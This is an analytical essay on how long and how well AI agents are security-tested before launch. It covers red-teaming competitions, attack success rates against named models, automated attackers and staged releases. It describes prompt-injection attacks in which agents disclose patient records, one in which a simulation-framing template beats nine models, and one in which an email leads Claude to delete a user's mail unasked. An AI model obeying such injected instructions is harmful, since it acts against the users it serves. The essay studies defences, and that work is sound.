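As a rule of thumb, if a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. More generally, after a period of length s without failure, the chance of lasting a further period t is s/(s + t).

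If 200 tester-days produce no findings for an agent, the rule gives an even chance that the next 200 will produce none either. Two thousand full-time outsiders would do that much work in a tenth of a day. The chance that they find nothing in their whole first day is 200/2,200, or 9%. This calculation assumes that nothing else is known about the agent's security, so a company with other good evidence, such as a design in which ordinary code blocks the harmful action, can reasonably be more confident.

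Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the same theory to attackers in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). In a large program whose flaws vary widely in difficulty, the failure rate after testing for a time t is roughly K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the program. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program about ten times as reliable. For the single flaw in the earlier example, ten times the testing would cut the chance of missing it by a factor of about 90, from 61% to 0.7%. A company that plans its review around one typical flaw will greatly overestimate the benefit of extending it.

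Anderson's main argument was that anything that makes flaws easier to find helps defenders and attackers equally, unless something favours one side. Before a launch, the company has the source code and a head start, while the outsiders' advantage is mostly that there are more of them.

Reliability theory assumes that engineers remove each flaw they find. Retraining a model against a prompt injection isn't guaranteed to remove the flaw, so the failure rate for injections could fall more slowly than K/t.

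### Two competitions

Red-teaming competitions are the closest thing to a controlled experiment with many outside testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them not yet released. The agents used simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and the attackers tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

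The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed in every category of misbehaviour that participants targeted. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions that used direct requests from the user and 27.1% of those that used indirect prompt injections, though a session could include several attempts. A review that tests only what users type would therefore miss the kind of attack that succeeded more often.

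Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

The ten tries measure how quickly someone can reuse a known attack on another model. They don't show that anyone can break an agent in ten tries, because these attacks had already beaten at least one model and a crowd had taken a month to find them. The result is still useful, since many people who attack a new agent at launch start with attacks that have worked before.

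More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and giving a model more time to reason made little consistent difference.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer competition that was harder to win. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

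The lowest of these rates, 0.5%, is difficult to measure with a small test. A tester making 100 attempts of similar quality would have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. However, nobody was repairing the models during the competition, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded copy of an old attack counted as a new success. The results therefore don't quite establish that the supply of attacks is endless.

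Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tested Opus 4.5 with only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have found no flaws, even though people in the same competition were beating the model with other attacks.

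Testers also differed greatly in skill. One participant came up with a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The discovery model counts all tester-days equally, but a large crowd helps partly because it is more likely to include someone this skilled. A company could hire 20 competent testers for another month without getting such a person.

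Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they point out that even low rates matter for an agent that processes thousands of outside documents a day.

### Success rates after one attempt and after 200

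An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives several results by number of attempts. The first set uses a benchmark built from 1,804 attacks on 37 scenarios by Gray Swan, the company behind both competitions. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
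|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks best in coding and ordinary tool use and worst when operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time.

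These are excellent scores by the standards of 2025, but they come from a fixed list of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such lists can create a false sense of security. It therefore used Shade for its coding tests. Shade is an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The results below are for models that reason before acting, with and without checks that inspect incoming content for injected instructions.

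| Model | Successful attempts, no checks | Scenarios broken, no checks | Successful attempts, with checks | Scenarios broken, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the strongest of these models on the fixed list, but Shade's attacks succeeded against it about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. This may be because Shade learned from earlier Claude models, and some newer models share more of their weaknesses than others do. The models' ranking depends on the attacker, so a company that ran only one of these tests could easily misjudge which model to put in its agent.

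The checks cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but Shade still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. However, Shade had unusually good conditions, because it had practised on the same scenarios and nobody blocked it after 50 suspicious failures.

Older results suggest how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that a single attack on the model while it was operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

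If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. They needed far more attempts because some situations can be exploited almost at once, while others withstand hundreds of attempts. A short test finds the easy ones, but its average success rate is little guide to the rest.

In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed. By the rule of three, the attack success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attackers no better than the one in the test.

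TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when the injection came directly through chat and higher rates when it came through tools and outside content. This fits the gap Zou and colleagues found between direct and indirect attacks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When there is no attacker, nobody adapts their methods to find flaws, but rare failures can still cause harm after launch because ordinary people use the product so many times. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something destructive on any given task. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including such an incident, while a million tasks after launch would produce about ten.

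*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of rare misbehavior from a test in which nothing went wrong. Tests normally record only whether the model misbehaved. The researchers instead estimated how likely it was to misbehave on each request, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. A request that looks harmless after one answer may have a 1% chance of producing a bad one.

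They then converted each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000, which the test was too small to include.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from only a small part of them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical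 method.

An estimate within a factor of ten is rough, but it is much more useful than a zero. The method also did fairly well when Jones and colleagues gave a model many roles and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

None of these experiments involved an agent carrying out long tasks with real tools, and repeating each such task hundreds of times would be slow and expensive. The method also assumes that requests after launch resemble those in the test, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. It would probably be most useful while a company's own staff are using the agent, when the company has records of real tasks and wants to know how close the agent came to doing something nobody had authorised.

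### Automated attackers before launch

If the main shortage is testers' time, automation is the obvious remedy. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas, which tries out its injections on a simulated agent first. OpenAI chose this method because an attack on a browser agent can take many steps to succeed or fail, and reinforcement learning can handle such delayed rewards. The attacker also learns more from each failure than an outsider would, because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users.

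OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, focusing on those that currently succeed. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the model's safety instructions, and other safeguards. In December 2025, two months after the Atlas launch, the company announced that the attacker had found a new class of prompt injections and that all users had received a retrained agent.

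A company can use this method before launch, because it needs only the agent, a simulator and a lot of computing power. OpenAI also feeds in attacks that it sees in real use, which are available only after launch. The attacker improves as the underlying models do, so a run in October might have missed what the December version found. OpenAI doesn't say when it first used the tool on Atlas, so it may have found the new class of attacks only in December because it started late, because the attacker had improved or because it had searched more.

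By 2026, companies were running such tools before release. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests, including those that used Shade, on the final version of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI now uses an automated attacker before it releases its most advanced models. Automated tools can also find ordinary bugs. Ethiack's testing agent broke OpenClaw in under two hours and needed only a running copy of the program, which the maintainers could have provided before anyone else had heard of the project.

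The time this saves depends on what the tool cannot find. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated attacker finds 69% of a product's flaws overnight, and that 20 people then spend ten days looking for the rest, with a 39% chance of finding each one, as in the earlier example. Together they would find 81% of the flaws. Without the tool, the same people would need more than 33 days to find as many.

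That is a large saving, but the example assumes conditions that favour the tool. The 69% comes from attacks on known defences, where the goal was clear and a program could score each attempt. Automated scoring is also unreliable. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because an attacking model can learn to produce failed attacks that the scorer counts as successes. A tool built to write injections would also be unlikely to find an undocumented setting like the one that exposed Muse's login token.

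Finding flaws faster does not shorten the time needed to fix them. If the company retrains the model, it has to repeat its 1,000 clean tests, because they were run on the old version. The testers also need to check that the agent still does its job, since a model that ignores every instruction in an email is safe from injection but of little use for handling email.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, raises a more basic objection in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025). He says red teaming and automated searches can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic". He thinks agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI's attacker found failures less obvious than he suggests, but he is right that finding more injections doesn't remove their cause.

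Outsiders can also automate their attacks, so Anderson's symmetry argument still applies. If the same tool makes everyone ten times as productive, the company's ten-day review finds the illustrative 400-day flaw 99% of the time, but outsiders also find the hard flaws more easily. The company gains most from what outsiders lack, which is access to the agent's private reasoning and the source code and, until launch day, the chance to search first.

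## Whether early discovery shows that testing was too short

When an outsider breaks a new agent within days, critics often conclude that the company should have tested it for longer. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The flaw surfaced unusually soon after launch.
2. The person who found it had no advantage that the company lacked.
3. More testing would have found it.
4. If the company had found it first, it would have fixed the flaw or delayed the launch.
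5. The harm avoided outweighs the cost of waiting.

All five conditions have to hold for the same flaw. The flaw that allowed file theft in Cowork easily meets the first two but probably fails the fourth, because Anthropic had received a report of the weakness before launch.

### How long ordinary software lasts

Most software has a quiet period after release before its first flaw becomes public. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) call this the honeymoon in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, using a database of more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, the shortest one day and the longest more than three years.

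Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones haven't been found yet. But in 62% of releases, the wait for the first exploitable flaw was longer than the gap between the first and the second, and the median ratio of the wait to the gap was 1.54. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers first have to learn a program, and that their familiarity with it affects the first discovery more than code quality does.

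The ten agents compared earlier had a median time to discovery of 14.5 days, but the honeymoon study measures time to publication. By that measure, the median for the same ten flaws is about 37 days, a third of the honeymoon study's figure. The first premise therefore holds for these agents, with some reservations. All ten are in the sample because someone found a flaw in them, while the honeymoon study includes many minor updates and covers nothing after 2008.

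A launch is judged by how soon its first flaw surfaces. Figures for typical flaws make the agents look much worse, but those figures cover every known flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of 71 months between the first vulnerable release of a JavaScript package and publication of the flaw. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) found an average of almost six years for Java libraries.

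The difference matters a lot when a product has many flaws. If n flaws each surface at the same constant rate, the median wait for the first is the median for a single flaw divided by n. Twenty flaws with a median of 71 months would produce a first discovery after about 108 days, and 60 flaws after about 36 days. So an early discovery doesn't show that the flaw was easy to find. (The constant rate is a simplification, because the honeymoon effect implies a slower start.)

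Attackers' familiarity with reused parts can also explain much of the agents' short honeymoon. In the older data, 77% of first flaws also affected earlier versions of the same program. Agents are new products made largely from parts that attackers already know. Antigravity reused Windsurf's code, and nearly every agent is vulnerable to some form of prompt injection. However, Clark and colleagues did not measure how long anyone had tested the programs, so their results don't show whether longer testing would have extended the honeymoon.

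The closest thing to a replication has the same lead author, so it is not independent. In 2011 the Firefox browser switched to releasing a new version every six weeks, each adding about 290,000 lines of code on average. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues found that only 16% of 617 flaws originated in these rapid releases, and fewer than half of those became public while the version that introduced them was still current. If hurried code were easy to break, most new flaws should have surfaced in it almost at once.

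### The same flaw in a famous product and an obscure one

Suppose two companies launch identical agents after identical ten-day reviews, and both contain the flaw from the earlier discovery model, which takes 400 tester-days to find on average. One agent is famous and attracts 2,000 people looking for flaws, while the other is obscure and attracts two. The flaw has a 99% chance of surfacing on the first day in the famous agent, but takes 200 days on average to surface in the obscure one. Both agents were tested equally, so time to discovery alone cannot measure how much testing an agent received.

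Data from real software mostly support the idea that popular products have more reported flaws. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, examined 381,993 packages written in the programming language PHP. Only 777 had ever had a reported flaw, and these were generally more popular than the rest. But an earlier study of Java packages concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security. Both studies were limited to reported flaws, so the unpopular packages may have had fewer people checking them.

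A high count of early flaws can wrongly suggest that a product was tested too little. Researchers reported 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 28 in Windows XP's first year. Yet Microsoft built Vista under its Security Development Lifecycle, a programme of security work at every stage of development, and built XP without it.

Fame doesn't excuse a company for flaws found soon after launch. Google and OpenAI could predict that thousands of people would attack their agents on the first day, so they had good reason to review those agents more thoroughly than an unknown start-up would.

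### Outsiders' numbers and the company's access

The second premise is stronger than it was a few years ago, because AI tools seem to have helped the owners of code most. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of language models in vulnerability research, compared public records from the first ten months of 2026 with those of a year earlier. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software, while third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, published 1.6 times as many. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain.

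*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Outside researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' products. The firms with access were evidently finding many of the flaws that outsiders would otherwise have reported.

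A company that develops frontier models can test its own agent with its strongest model before outsiders have access to that model, so it is harder for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to argue that outsiders had better tools. Outsiders still outnumber a company's own testers. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and teams credited with finding flaws in 2026, up from 3,987 the year before, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits.

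So only some of those who found flaws had an advantage over the developer. PromptArmor attacked Cowork with a published method that Anthropic could have tried itself, whereas the red-teaming competitor whose template worked on nine models had a rare skill.

### More days or a better method

Longer testing removes easy flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examined how often a second person reports the same flaw in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Its results suggest that flaws are easier to find in development versions and that the easiest tend to be found and patched before the stable release. If an outsider finds a flaw in an afternoon and several others find it independently, a few more days of competent review would very likely have caught it.

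For flaws that are harder to find, the testing method can matter more than how long testing lasts. Firefox had been public for over two decades when Mozilla began searching it with Anthropic's models in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in one release. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Years of testing and public use had missed these flaws, and another month of the same would probably have missed most of them too.

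From July to October 2026, researchers reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws aged ten years or more per month as in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but of only 2% to 3% of flaws in other software, so the increase may not be typical of all software.

The third premise is therefore often true if it refers to "more testing" but false if it refers to "longer testing". A stronger automated attacker could find flaws in a second week of testing that the old one would miss in a second month.

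### A flaw the company already knew about

If a researcher reports a serious flaw a month before launch and the company closes the report by mistake, somebody else may demonstrate the same flaw on launch day. Doubling the length of the review would not have helped unless the extra time led someone to reopen the report, because the company already had the finding and mishandled it.

Products shipped with known flaws long before AI agents. In the honeymoon study, about 21% of first flaws were already public when the new version came out, and counting these cases cuts the median honeymoon from 110 days to 83. Windows 7 was found on its release day to be vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP. By contrast, *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* reports only ten releases in its data that shipped with an already documented flaw. The difference at least suggests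 that shipping known flaws is avoidable.

Even a company that takes a report seriously may need longer to fix the flaw than to find it. The Zero Day Initiative passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster, with a median of 44 days in 2025 for outside reports. If an extra fortnight of review found a flaw of this kind, the company might have to delay the launch by several months.

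These medians probably overstate how long an urgent fix takes. Vendors with a four-month deadline can let a report wait. The maintainers of OpenClaw fixed a takeover flaw in two days. How a report arrives also matters. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that AI companies and others sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports carefully. A company reviewing its own product should do better than either group, because the people who find a flaw can talk to the people who wrote the code.

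Suppose a company doubles its review from ten days to twenty, and the second half reveals only prompt injections that it is willing to launch with. The agent launches ten days later, and outsiders demonstrate the same injections on the first day. Users are no safer than they would have been with the shorter review. The extra days could have helped if the findings had led the company to change, for example, which accounts the agent can use by default or whether it must ask before sending anything. Without such changes, the extra testing only gives the company a more accurate idea of the risk its users are taking.

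### How often attackers use a published flaw

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. The security firm VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws that received CVE numbers in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Another firm, Rapid7, made a narrower count that covers only high-severity and critical flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The review by Lbath and colleagues uses the catalogue of exploited flaws maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

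| Source and period | Newly exploited flaws | Time from publication to exploitation | Exploited on or before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | 495 | Median 80 days | 23% |
| Pogorelec, third quarter of 2026 | 43, high-severity and critical only | Average 3 days, with 71% in the first week | Not stated |
| Lbath and colleagues, 2022 to 2026 | Not comparable | Median 2 to 5 days each year | 24% to 30% each year |

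Garrity's median of 80 days is compatible with the 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues report. Lbath and colleagues count only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, while Garrity includes flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years later. Together, the results suggest that attackers never exploit most published flaws but exploit a minority almost immediately.

The trend is less clear. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose much less. Google's figures, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), show exploited flaws rising from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. So attackers are using more flaws,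 but a smaller share of those published. Lbath and colleagues see no noticeable change in how quickly attacks follow publication.

There is little comparable data on agents. Garrity identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including tools for building models and running automated workflows. In LangFlow, one of the workflow tools, attackers stole login credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Prompt injections often receive no CVE number, so such catalogues would miss many attacks on agents even if somebody noticed them.

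### Whether the delay would have been worth it

A rough calculation shows how much the fifth premise depends on the chance of an attack. Let C be the cost of one day's delay and q the chance that attackers would use the flaw. In the discovery model, doubling a ten-day review raises the chance of finding the 400-day flaw by 24 percentage points. If the company fixes what it finds, the delay is worthwhile when the harm from an attack exceeds 10C/(0.24q).

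If an attack is certain, the harm must exceed about 42 times the daily cost of delay to justify delaying the launch. If the chance of attack is 1.4%, the rate for published flaws in general, the harm must exceed about 3,000 times the daily cost. These thresholds are lower when testing finds several flaws in the same ten days, as it usually would.

The general rate is probably too low for the worst flaws in popular agents. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's count, 34 required neither a login nor any action by the victim, and EchoLeak, the data theft in Microsoft's Copilot, worked without a click. At least two teams also found the OpenClaw flaw within days of each other, and criminals could have found it just as easily. By comparison, Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched flaws each year.

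In a study of Project Glasswing, Mosk found that the share of the selected firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. He concludes that the model helped defenders find flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. When a firm publishes more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half even if no attacks were prevented. The result is better evidence that publishing many more flaws did not bring more attacks than that finding flaws first prevented them.

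### Longer review and learning from release

Advocates of secure development, including Microsoft with its Security Development Lifecycle, make the most systematic case for more security work before launch. They hold that removing flaws early costs less and keeps the product safer throughout its life. *Moving Targets*, which argues against them, cites a 2010 finding by the research firm Aberdeen Group that companies with structured security programmes got back four times what they spent each year. METR called its three weeks with o3 relatively short and has pressed for more time for testing in its own field.

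The case is strongest for flaws the company can fix completely. Before launch, the company has no users to harm and no installed copies to update. After launch, a fix protects only the people who install it, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that organisations had fully repaired just 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* raises the objection that a patch can reveal a flaw attackers would never have found, but this has little force before launch, because attackers have no earlier version to compare with the patched one.

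Clark and colleagues make the opposing case in *Moving Targets*. Firefox's six-week versions had 465 publicly disclosed flaws over a period in which its slower, more stable edition had 420, all of which also affected the six-week versions. Holding code back had therefore improved safety very little. They argue that frequent change gives a product repeated honeymoons, because attackers have to keep relearning it. OpenAI also relies partly on what it learns after release, feeding attacks seen in real use into the automated attacker that tests Atlas.

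This reasoning applies better to browsers than to agents. A new version of Firefox replaces code that attackers have studied, but a new version of an agent usually remains open to prompt injection, and many old attacks still work after the model changes. A company can learn things from real attacks that its own testers would miss, but those attacks harm the people using the agent at the time, few of whom will have knowingly agreed to that.

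### What each kind of early flaw counts against

A flaw found two days after launch can be evidence that testing was too short, that its scope was too narrow, or that the company should not have launched, depending on what it looked for and what it knew.

| Kind of early flaw | Example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| New, easy to find, and within what the testers examined | Gemini CLI's faulty command check, if Google's testers examined it | Length, or the quality of the testers' work |
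| New, and outside what the testers examined | Possibly the undocumented setting in Muse's Mac app | Scope |
| Harmful behaviour that appears only on long, ordinary tasks | OpenAI's agents attacking websites while looking for public data | Scope |
| Inherited, with no sign that the product team knew | File theft in Cowork, if its designers never saw the October report | Scope, and the handling of old reports |
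| Known before launch and left in place | Antigravity's data leaks, if Google's product team knew of the Windsurf reports | The decision to ship |
| A reworded prompt injection | The clipboard attack on Atlas | The decision to ship with those permissions |

Several rows contain an "if" because the companies have not published enough about their reviews. Too little testing time is the hardest fault to establish from outside, because a critic would need to know that the testers were looking in the right place with suitable methods and stopped because they ran out of time.

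Apollo Research came closest to meeting that standard when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally because it had too little time. That is good evidence that the time was too short for Apollo's purpose, whether or not anyone found a flaw after launch.

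## Releasing an agent in stages

A company can limit the harm from flaws it missed before launch by releasing the agent in stages. It can open the product to larger and larger groups, or start with tight limits and loosen them over time. Flaws can then surface while the agent has few users or can do little damage.

### Limits and labels

| Option | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | Who faces the risk, usually people who know about it | Project Mariner, an early browser agent from Google |
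| Capped pilot | The number of users | Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 users |
| One paid plan, country or platform first | The number of users, but only roughly | Muse in the US, Atlas on the Mac |
| Logged-out browsing | The accounts a hijacked agent can reach | Atlas |
| Watch mode | The time an agent works unobserved on sensitive sites | Atlas |
| Confirmation before purchases | Spending without the user's knowledge | OpenAI's Wallet |
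| Vetted access for specialists | Who can use dangerous capabilities | Claude Mythos |
| Remote switch-off | How long a known flaw stays open | Agents that run on the company's servers |
| A label such as "research preview" or "beta" | Nothing by itself | Claude Cowork |

Anthropic used the label "research preview" both for a pilot with 1,000 people and for Cowork, which anyone could pay to use, so users can learn little from the label about how widely a product is available.

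OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced warning labels and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who face advanced attacks, such as executives. In this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so a hijacked model cannot send data to an attacker by visiting a live site. The setting also turns off Agent Mode and file downloads. OpenAI offered it to organisations first and extended it to personal accounts in June.

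OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. A developer who gives Codex internet access sees an explanation of the dangers, but the label doesn't block anything. On the same settings screen, the developer can reduce exposure by restricting Codex to a list of approved sites. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers the risk low enough for general use.

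Willison likes Lockdown Mode because ordinary code enforces it and a manipulated model cannot override it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT without it cannot fully block a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI more or less concedes this by acknowledging that current safeguards don't fully address the risks of some network features.

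Confirmations also vary in strength. According to Atlas's help page on launch day, OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before many important actions (Willison, 2025), but a hijacked model may not ask. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

OpenAI's Wallet, which lets an agent pay for things, uses stronger confirmation. According to *Note de lansare* (OpenAI, 2026), the user sees the merchant, items and total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. A hijacked agent can't supply either, and it never sees the real card number. It could still propose a bad purchase, so the protection depends on the user reading the screen.

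Logged-out browsing protects users better than Watch Mode, because an agent without credentials cannot misuse them even if a prompt injection succeeds. Watch Mode works only if the browser recognises a sensitive site, which it failed to do in Willison's quick test. OpenAI's security chief recommended logged-in browsing for narrow tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, on very trusted sites. Willison objected that this leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone.

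A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch off a faulty feature for everyone at once. OpenClaw's maintainers can publish a fix within two days, but people run OpenClaw on their own computers and may never install the fix. A business customer may also want its own off switch. Anthropic gave administrators one for Claude in Chrome in December 2025, along with lists of sites the agent may or may not visit.

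### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic has documented the staged release of its browser extension unusually well. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which uses the extension's original name, the company said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before general availability and argued that internal testing could not reproduce the variety of requests people make and sites they visit.

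Anthropic sought 1,000 volunteers for the pilot who were comfortable letting Claude act for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or especially sensitive. Users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services.

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Claude was in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which it asks for fewer confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also tried four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields. The defences cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made, so the true rate could be well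 above zero.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", but noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode and that the default settings kept the user more involved. That rate is much easier to defend for a release to 1,000 informed volunteers than for a general launch.

Anthropic then widened access in steps:

| Date | Who could use it | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
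| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs at once |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and plans that need only one approval |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows, and control from Anthropic's desktop and coding products |
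| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Automatic approval of actions that Claude judges safe |

Each step after the first gave the agent new powers as well as more users. Changing one at a time would have been more cautious, because the possible harm depends on both how many people use the agent and what it may do for each of them. If incidents had risen after 24 November, Anthropic would have found it harder to tell whether the cause was the larger number of users or the plans that the agent ran without further questions.

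Anthropic had promised to expand access as its safety measures improved. It did so twice in September, the first time only three weeks into the pilot, but its release notes for those expansions include no new attack success rates. With the November expansion, it published results from tests using an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic found that, against the Sonnet 4 model, the safeguards from the start of the pilot reduced this attacker's success rate only from 13.8% to 10.7%. In the August test, the new defences had cut the success rate by more than half. The improved November safeguards reduced the new attacker's success rate to 2.0%.

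By the time of general availability, even those safeguards looked weak. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a new test with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. These are the main results since the pilot began:

| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
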